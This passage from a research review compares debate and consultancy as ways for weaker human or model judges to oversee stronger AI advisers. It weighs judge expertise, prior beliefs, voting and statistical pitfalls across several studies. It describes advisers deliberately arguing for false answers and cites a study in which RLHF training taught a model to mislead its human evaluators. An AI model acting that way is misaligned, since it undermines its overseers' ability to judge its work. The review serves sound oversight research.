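The five judges had practised on stories, where they did well, but the pilots cannot show whether that skill transfers to a new subject, because no inexperienced judges answered the same questions and there was no unaided baseline. The judges' 80% accuracy in debates is close to the 88% that Khan and colleagues' annotators reached on stories, though with 20 debates the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. One judge reported working out the computation step by step without relying on the advisers. Experience may have helped these judges, or the questions may have been easier for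 laypeople than the researchers intended.

The judges did not develop the habit of checking claims about code online. In the story experiments, software confirmed that quotations were genuine, and the judges had nothing to look up. With code, a dishonest adviser could in principle invent a consistent but false account of how the programming language works, and the judge's defence was to search the web. The judges visited fewer than one site per session on average. Several searched for the name of a single variable, which the programmer makes up and which means nothing outside that function.

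A commenter on the post found this puzzling and doubted that such judges resembled the people who would oversee very capable AI systems. The commenter said the judges could have taken the obvious step of asking both advisers what to search for. The objection is fair for debate, where better searching might have corrected some of the four errors. Better searching could hardly have improved consultancy, where the judges made only one mistake. The researchers deliberately chose non-programmers so that the gap between the judges and current models would be like the one that might one day exist between human experts and much stronger models.

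### Laypeople on specialist subjects

Experiments on specialist subjects have so far mostly used laypeople or language models as judges. Carro and colleagues used laypeople for science, and Elasky and colleagues used language models for code.

Recchia and colleagues asked laypeople questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to it. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but the arguments did help on questions the model got wrong. This hints that hearing both sides protects laypeople from a mistaken model, but the analysis was exploratory.

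### Specialists with one AI adviser

A doctor or programmer checking an AI's answer is in a similar position to a consultancy judge, except that the AI is usually meant to give the correct answer. Studies of such checks can't measure the gap between debate and consultancy because nobody argues the other side. But they show how well specialist knowledge protects a judge from the bad advice that makes consultancy fail.

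In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, on functions from HumanEval, the source of the first pilot's questions. The programmers had to decide whether an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of a function's output, was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the incorrect ones, which would be an accuracy of about 61% if scored like a consultancy. Only 10% noticed the error in the worst case, an assertion that failed when a list contained the same item twice. Plain-English explanations did not improve the programmers' judgments overall.

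The non-programmers' 95% in consultancy does not mean that they judged code better than programmers. The non-programmers had to find one output for one input and could cross-examine an adviser, while the programmers had to decide whether a general rule held for every possible input.

Specialists' error rates also depend on the AI they are judging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten computing students with Python experience to judge programs for APPS problems. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They misjudged 31% of the programs before the researchers trained the model on a stand-in for human approval, and 46% afterwards. Because the group of judges was the same, the increase came from the model. Its programs were hardly more often correct after training, but their errors were harder to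 find.

The clearest sign that a judge's skill matters comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below averages the other two, as consultancy scoring would.

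| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 50% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 53% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 64% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was good, but when it was bad, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still wrong more than half the time. If an opposing debater could raise every group's accuracy to 80%, debate would improve accuracy by 30 percentage points for the inexperienced radiologists and 16 for the very experienced ones. The benefit of debate would then depend heavily on the judge's experience, but nobody has run these debates. The radiologists also had reason to trust the suggestions, while judges in a consultancy know that the adviser may be lying.

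Other medical evidence only partly agrees. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI advice more often than their seniors and specialists did. But in the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, years of experience had no significant effect. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% with AI advice and 75% without it. The AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it was a good strategy for junior and senior clinicians alike, and experience could make little difference. This explanation fits Kaufman and Murali's study of programmers less well, because half of the assertions in it were wrong and experience still did not predict accuracy.

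One medical experiment partly tested the effect of showing specialists more than one answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without help, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points over working without help. The list raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

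Listing rival answers therefore did not make these specialists more critical. But one model had written and ranked the whole list, so the radiologists could see which answer it favored, and nobody argued for the alternatives. GPT-4's first choice was also less accurate in the list format (65%) than in the step-by-step format (80%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model did equally well in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared.

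### Why a judge with the text is not a specialist

Text-access judges know more than ordinary judges because they are given an article that contains the answer, so they are not a substitute for the missing specialists. Kenton and colleagues could compare them with ordinary judges only on extractive tasks, where such an article exists. Most questions in medicine or programming have no such article.

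All five judges in the code pilots could see the complete function, so they were literally text-access judges, but they couldn't work out what it did. Understanding a story takes only ordinary reading ability, though it does take time. When Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers the full *QuALITY* passage but only three minutes, the readers misjudged between 41% and 59% of the model's answers, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

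A specialist usually has only part of the knowledge a question requires, unlike a judge who has the full text and time to read it. A radiologist may recognise a bad argument about a scan without being able to name the disease, and debate might help such a judge more than it helps a layperson or someone who already has the answer. Specialists can also be confidently wrong in ways that a reader of an unfamiliar story can't. For example, a programmer might recognise base conversion and confidently choose 22, the wrong answer.

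High accuracy among specialists also would not prove that a protocol had helped them. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, they found signs that participants had given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. Specialists could do the same in a debate or a consultancy, so an experiment would have to record what they believed before any adviser spoke.

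## Judges who already hold a belief about the answer

Two experiments have compared debate with consultancy on real-world claims after recording what the judges believed about the subject. In both, judges were more accurate with debate, whether they held the accepted view or rejected it, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four groups (two per experiment). Debate did little more than consultancy to correct mistaken judges. Its advantage came mostly from judges who were right at the start and stayed right.

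### What a story removes

Judges in the *QuALITY* experiments had no settled opinions about the stories because they had never read them. They could still guess, and Khan and colleagues' unaided judges were right 60% of the time, but those guesses were easy to give up. A belief about vaccines can be harder to give up, because a judge may have held it for years and argued about it with relatives.

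Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why this matters:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

Suppose the arguments in a debate triple a judge's odds on the correct answer. A judge who starts out 50% sure of the correct answer goes from odds of 1 to odds of 3, which is 75%. A judge who starts at 80% finishes at 92%. But a judge who starts at 20% goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 0.75, which is 43%, and still picks the wrong answer. All three judges gave the evidence the same weight, and none reasoned badly.

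Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, would make things worse. If the third judge treated the same arguments as half as strong, they would finish at 27%. Judges who haven't read a story differ mainly in how they weigh the evidence about it, but on real questions they also differ in their starting beliefs.

### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with opposing views on the pandemic. They used the research platform Prolific to survey 650 English-speaking Americans who had declared themselves for or against COVID-19 vaccines. The survey asked where the virus came from, whether vaccines were safe and effective, and whether masks gave real protection. The researchers shortlisted 158 people for clear and consistent answers and a balanced mix of backgrounds, then kept 68 who had answered thoroughly. Half of them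 held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o, which also served as adviser, matched each judge with up to 15 claims related to the survey questions. A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then exchanged three rounds of messages with one or two advisers and answered again. Advisers could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the wrong answer. The judges completed 448 sessions under each protocol.

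A judge's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of how accurately they judged particular claims. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a person who distrusts masks might accept more readily than a person who defends them. Another claim was about whether men produce more antibodies than women, a question on which neither group has an obvious position. Before hearing from any adviser, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. Because the two groups held opposing opinions but were almost equally accurate, the experiment is a weaker test of whether debate corrects false beliefs than one would expect from their labels.

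### What the 15.2 and 4.7 points compare

| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

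Rahman and colleagues report an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, 71.1% with 55.9% for mainstream judges and 69.0% with 64.3% for sceptics. Debate itself raised each group's accuracy by about 7 points.

Debate therefore came out ahead in both groups, and the groups differed because of what happened in consultancy, where mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The results for honest and dishonest consultants help to explain this:

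| Judges | Believed honest consultants | Believed dishonest consultants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | 64% |

Both groups usually believed an honest consultant, but the sceptics were much better at resisting a dishonest one. People who distrust official advice on vaccines may also be slower to trust an AI adviser, so the sceptics' advantage may have come more from general wariness than from their opinions on COVID-19. The experiment did not test this explanation.

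The last column averages the two kinds of consultant equally, as Khan and colleagues did. Mainstream judges happened to face slightly more dishonest consultants than honest ones, which lowered their raw score to 55.9%. Equal weighting raises it to 57.3% and reduces their gap from 15.2 to 13.8 points. The sceptics' gap stays at 4.7 points.

The sceptics' gap could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2, although a chart caption gives a value below 0.01. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the session counts is about −4 to 14 points, which fits the larger p-value. For mainstream judges, the interval is about 6 to 24 points.

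The difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues tested it with a model that accounted for repeated judgements by the same person and got a p-value of 0.13. Their results suggest but do not establish that debate helps one group of judges more than the other.

### The debate judges were a selected group

All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had already practised on an average of six or seven consultancies each.

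This could explain part of the 10-point gap. Suppose the 17 judges who did not continue had been right in 50% of their consultancies and had contributed a quarter of the sessions. The other 51 would have scored about 63% in consultancy, and their gap between debate and consultancy would have been 7 points. The two sets of judges started with similar accuracy, so the selected group probably knew no more about COVID-19 than the full group. They may still have been better at following an argument, the skill the researchers had selected them for. A fairer comparison would use only the sessions of the 51 judges who worked under both protocols.

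In the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add climate claims and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points with human judges across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues, by contrast, chose subjects on which most people would have weak beliefs. Their ten topics were supersonic aircraft, 3D printing of organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. Each topic had ten narrower questions. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific for five experiments and kept 507. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions.

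Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two answers to a narrower question and said how confident they were. The correct answer to one question, about American policy in the 1970s, was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that it funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable.

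Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Each debater also had to defend the general belief behind its answer. The debater with the correct answer pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. A judge who doubted that supersonic airliners had ever flown would therefore hear one debater attack that doubt and the other support it.

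The general belief was a much better guide to judges' answers here than in the COVID-19 experiment:

| General belief | Protocol | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Right | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Wrong | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
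| All | Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Judges were again more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 12 points when their general belief was right and by 10 when it was wrong. These gaps are similar, though with so few judges a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Accuracy itself depended heavily on the belief, and judges with the wrong one were right less than half the time even after a debate.

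The gap for all judges together is 9 points, smaller than the gap in either group, because 49% of the debate judges held the wrong general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges. If each protocol had used equal numbers of both kinds of judge, accuracy would have been about 57% in debate and 46% in consultancy, a gap of 11 points.

Some of the judges counted as wrong may have had good reason to disagree, since the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them. For instance, the researchers treated it as true that 3D printing has allowed people to make human organs. Someone who takes "organs" to mean whole, working ones could reasonably disagree.

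Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changed judges' general belief or only their answer to one question. Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But accuracy before the debate was about 51%, and 58.4% is not significantly better than chance for a group of this size. The result is compatible with either a lasting change of belief or no change.

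### A gain in one condition and none in the other

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, based on separate tests of the change within each condition. In the debate condition, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy condition, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one (p = 1.0).

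These two tests do not show that debate and consultancy differ. Consultancy's change of −2.5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +12, so consultancy could have helped judges a good deal without this experiment detecting it. Finding out whether debate is better requires comparing the two conditions directly.

The simplest comparison is of the judges' accuracy at the end, when 53 of 92 were right in the debate condition and 39 of 80 in the consultancy condition. The gap is 8.9 percentage points, with an interval from about −6 to 24 and a p-value of about 0.24. A difference of this size would be common even if the protocols worked equally well.

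Comparing changes in accuracy makes the evidence for debate look much stronger, because the debate judges started 10 points lower. Their accuracy rose by 16.3 points, while accuracy with consultancy fell by 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.03).

A group that scores unusually low by chance tends to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing useful happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Many of the judges' first answers were close to guesses, since their average confidence was below 60 out of 100. If the debate judges had guessed badly at first, some of them would have picked the right answer on a second try without any help. Judges who stuck to their first guess would not show this effect, so it probably explains only part of the gain.

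In the paper's other experiments, another 232 people read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. Their individual answers provide a check because, up to that point, they had done the same task as the 92 debate judges.

| What judges saw | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
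| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All debates | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The two additional groups started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, less than the 16 points in the main experiment. These smaller gains are consistent with the low starting point having inflated the main result. Across all 324 judges, the gain was about 10 points.

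With these judges included, debate and consultancy started almost level, and comparing final results gives nearly the same result as comparing changes from the start. Debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy (p ≈ 0.11), and the changes differed by 13 points (p ≈ 0.10). Debate probably did better, but 80 consultancy judges are too few to be confident about it. An experiment would need about 390 judges under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

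A few other differences could have widened or narrowed the gap. Judges questioned the consultant live but only read the debates, which the models had produced in advance. Judges earned an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Carro and colleagues also dropped more than a quarter of the people they recruited. Some had failed an attention check that came after the debate or consultancy, so the protocol may have affected who remained.

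### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges would do better than one by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 groups in all. The members of a group never met. The researchers combined their answers by simple majority and by a weighted vote in which confident judges counted for more.

Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards under weighted voting, and from 43.1% to 62.5% under simple majority voting. After the debate, weighted voting was right for only two more groups out of 72 than majority voting. Khan and colleagues had also found that pooling judges' answers helped, but their judges were right far more often to begin with.

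Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge when judges are right more than half the time, and less accurate when they are right less than half the time. If each judge is right 44% of the time, the majority is expected to be right 41% of the time. In the experiment, with weighted voting, groups in which most members held the right general belief reached 86% accuracy, while groups in which most held the wrong one reached 44%. A panel therefore offers little protection against a misconception that most of its members share.

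The researchers did not group the consultancy judges in a similar way. Voting might have helped consultancy too, so the 65.3% can't be used to estimate the gap between the protocols.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, the 127 people in the human discussion condition spent 3 to 10 minutes in chat rooms of two to four participants, with one of the researchers as a neutral coordinator. Seven of them gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one, leaving accuracy at 62%. Their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 by the end of the discussion. The paper also reports that in panels of identical AI judges, minorities switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

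### Right answers kept and wrong answers corrected

Final accuracy depends on how often judges who start with the right answer keep it and how often those who start with the wrong answer correct it. A protocol can improve either rate. The published figures are enough to calculate both rates for all of Carro and colleagues' debate and consultancy judges and for Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges.

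| Judges | Protocol | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 87% | 43% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 64% | 42% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | Debate | 84% | 35% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | Consultancy | 56% | 41% |

In both experiments, judges were far more likely to keep a right answer after a debate than after a consultancy, but about equally likely to correct a wrong one. Many people in Carro and colleagues' experiment corrected their judgments through debate, as the paper's title claims, but a similar share did so with a single consultant.

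In the COVID-19 results, 75% of judges who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when an honest consultant argued unopposed for the truth. Only 19% did when a dishonest consultant supported their mistake. The results suggest that debate falls between the two because a mistaken judge hears both the correction and a defence of the mistake.

Judges who start with the right answer risk being talked out of it by a dishonest consultant. In Rahman and colleagues' study, such consultants succeeded about half the time. In a debate, the other adviser defends the judge's original answer.

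This bears on how the choice of judges could change the gap. If *a* is the share of judges who start with the right answer, then

gap = *a* × (difference in right answers kept) + (1 − *a*) × (difference in wrong answers corrected)

In the technology experiments, debate's lead over consultancy was about +28 points among judges who started out right and −6 points among those who started out wrong. If those differences held for all judges, debate would lead by 21 points in a group that starts out right 80% of the time, by 11 points in one that is right half the time, and by less than 1 point in one that is right 20% of the time. Two studies with identical protocols could then report very different gaps because one had recruited better-informed judges.

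However, the rates probably do vary between judges. Judges with the wrong general belief about a technology were rarely right at the start, yet debate still finished 10 points ahead among them. That difference is too uncertain to confirm or refute the calculation, because there were only 45 judges under one protocol and 32 under the other.

Confidence may matter too. Rahman and colleagues divided their sessions by how sure judges had been of their first answer:

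| Confidence in first answer | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 76.7% | 56.4% | +20 |
| Moderate (40–70) | 66.7% | 56.3% | +10 |
| Strong (70–100) | 70.7% | 63.4% | +7 |

Debate did better than consultancy at every confidence level, but its lead was smallest when judges were most confident. The percentages in the top row imply only about 30 debates and 55 consultancies, so this trend could be due to chance. Among judges who were confident and wrong, consultancy corrected 42% and debate 33%. That difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.29), but it provides no evidence that debate is better at changing a confident judge's mind.

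## Language models in place of human judges

Most language models, like most groups of people, judge more accurately with debate than with consultancy when the experimenters decide which answer the consultant defends. The gap in accuracy varies widely between models, however, and a model told to hold a false belief did better with consultancy. These results are good evidence that the choice of judge can change the gap, but they don't reliably indicate how large it would be for people.

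### The same transcripts with a stronger judge

Human judging is slow. Khan and colleagues' annotators spent more than a thousand hours on it, whereas *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* draws on about five million model calls. Researchers can also give the same transcripts to a weak model and a strong one and attribute any difference in accuracy to the judge, which is hard to do with people. No human study described here has given the same transcripts to groups of people chosen to differ in skill.

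Khan and colleagues made this comparison with 400 questions about stories. GPT-4-Turbo played the advisers and questioned the consultants, and several models then judged the same transcripts. Every judge was more accurate in debates than in consultancies. Stronger judges were clearly more accurate in debates but hardly more accurate in consultancies, so the gap grew with the judge's ability.

In the paper's main results, model judges were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. They scored 48% unaided and 92.5% when they could read the story. The 54% means that they believed honest consultants only 8 percentage points more often than dishonest ones. Perhaps even a strong model can do little with a transcript that leaves out the decisive passage, but the human annotators were right in 78% of consultancies, so they clearly found some useful evidence.

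Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts reduced the model's errors in debates by 19%, raising accuracy by about 4 points, but slightly lowered accuracy in consultancies. A majority vote can correct mistakes that vary between attempts, so the model's mistakes in consultancies were probably more consistent.

The accuracy gap between debate and consultancy also depended on the number of rounds. Judges became more accurate in longer consultancies, as dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but weak judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate in longer debates. With the same weak judge, debate's lead would therefore have been smaller after six rounds than after two.

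### How much of the missing accuracy each protocol recovers

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between people and models because the two start from different places. Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between the unaided baseline and text-access accuracy that a protocol covers:

performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (text-access accuracy − unaided accuracy)

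For models in debates, using the unrounded accuracy of 75.6%, this is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 62%. The full comparison looks like this:

| Judges | Unaided | Text access | Debate | Consultancy | Recovered by debate | Recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 92.5% | 75.6% | 54% | 62% | 13% |
| People | 60% | 89% | 88% | 78% | 97% | 62% |

The estimate that debate recovered 97% of the distance for human judges is almost certainly too high, because 89% is a low estimate of what people could score with the text. Pooled verdicts on debates reached 95% to 98% accuracy on the human test's questions, and careful readers of the stories should be able to match that. If people with the text could score 97%, debate would have recovered 76% of the distance and consultancy 49%.

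The measure can also fall while a judge improves. Suppose a weak model scores 44% unaided, 80% with the text and 54% in consultancy (invented figures), so it recovers 28% of the distance. A stronger model that also scores 54% in consultancy, but 48% unaided and 92.5% with the text, recovers 13%. The stronger model has more to gain from the full text, but the consultant is no worse at informing it. Khan and colleagues found this kind of decline in consultancy as their judge models improved.

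People were more accurate than the models under both protocols, by 12 points in debates and 24 in consultancies. Their debate-consultancy gap was therefore 10 points, compared with about 22 for the models. Among the models, better judges had larger gaps, so the model results alone would have suggested an even larger gap for people. GPT-4-Turbo's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo included little of the wariness that helped people judge dishonest consultants.

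### Position, length and confidence

Khan and colleagues found that swapping the labels A and B could change a model's verdict even when the arguments stayed the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most affected, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people. GPT-4-Turbo tended to be less confident when a swap changed its verdict, but in a quarter of those cases it was more than 98% confident in both verdicts.

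Position bias moves accuracy towards 50%. If a judge would be right in 85% of debates but decides 20% of them by position alone, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%. Kenton and colleagues found more position bias in debate than under the other protocols, so their results may understate debate's advantage. To counter the bias, Khan and colleagues had models judge every debate twice, once with the answers in each order. Kenton and colleagues found that randomizing the order was enough to measure average accuracy.

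Model judges also favoured long arguments. When Khan and colleagues raised the target length from 100 to 200 and then 300 words, the same debaters won more often, so the main experiments had strict word limits. The judges sometimes trusted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts that the human annotators judged, while the annotators were underconfident in debates. An overseer who wanted to recheck only the doubtful verdicts could therefore rely more on the annotators' confidence than on the model's, especially in consultancies, where the model was often confident and wrong. However, the human judges at New York University and those who judged COVID-19 claims were overconfident near the top of the confidence scale.

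A name such as "GPT-4-Turbo" or "Gemini" doesn't fully describe a model judge, because its prompt and training also matter, roughly as screening and training do for a human judge. Showing GPT-4-Turbo four worked examples raised its accuracy in debates by about 6 points, but doing the same with GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't help. Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the New York University debates between people. It improved when trained to give only the correct answer and got worse when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Kenton and colleagues, using other models and tasks, found no significant benefit from six examples.

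### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results on *QuALITY* would hold on other tasks. Their experiments used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others, in which nothing was hidden from the judge, covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, formal logic and arithmetic. The last combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the advisers, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images.

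Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference was statistically significant for the one with images. Against direct answering, where the judge gets no help at all, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
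| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

A judge can do better with debate than with consultancy and still do worse than with no adviser. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

They attribute the pattern to Gemma 7B being too weak to learn much from a debate, and to Gemini Pro 1.5 having little to learn from copies of itself. They also suspect that models get little practice at judging arguments because companies train them mostly to answer questions directly. A review of 24 mistaken verdicts by Gemini Pro 1.5 gives this some support. On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In Khan and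 colleagues' debates, by contrast, human judges usually erred because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

The ranking of debate and consultancy changed when the consultant could choose which answer to defend, a setup called open consultancy. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given and the other must oppose it. When the article was hidden from the judge, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. The model that chose the answer was right 88% of the time on these tasks, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been equally accurate, and hearing an opponent could easily lower a judge's accuracy. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

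Open debate was much better at exposing the choosing model's mistakes than open consultancy, where judges found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. This matters if the verdicts will train the model, because approving its wrong answers teaches it to repeat them. The judges were the same throughout, so the reversal in overall accuracy came from the change in rules.

### Judges that check what the critic says

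*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examines when a second adviser becomes useful if no information is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. In the debate condition, a critic also reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compares debate with open consultancy because neither model has to defend an answer it would reject.

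The paper reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Each label, "correct" or "incorrect", has its own F1 score, which falls when the judge misses cases or applies the label wrongly. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75% of solutions are correct and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

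| Task | Advisers | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
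| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The three gains were statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. It tended to report the disagreement without working out which side was right.

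There were only five pairings, and the advisers changed along with the judges, so the results can't isolate the judge's contribution. They do suggest that judging takes a more specific skill than general ability, since a judge that summarises two positions and picks one gains little from a good objection.

On harder questions, a judge may be unable to check the advisers' answers at all. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave weaker models expert-level questions on which two stronger models had disagreed. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two answers. Their accuracy rose to 62.1% when the advisers could change their minds and tried to settle the disagreement together. The judge's ability matters less when fewer disagreements remain at the end,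 but this depends on the advisers honestly looking for the answer. The protocol offers no extra protection against a dishonest adviser.

### Newer models and facts they already knew

Carro and colleagues had newer models judge the debates about unfamiliar technologies written for their human study. Each model answered a question, read a debate on it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debate appeared in both orders, giving about 200 verdicts per model.

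| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at the same level, but GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 declined. Each change was only 11 or 12 verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, declined far more.

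Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. Claude Sonnet 4 would then be too close, and Gemma-3-4B too weak. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. It is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been even closer to the debaters and gained less from debate.

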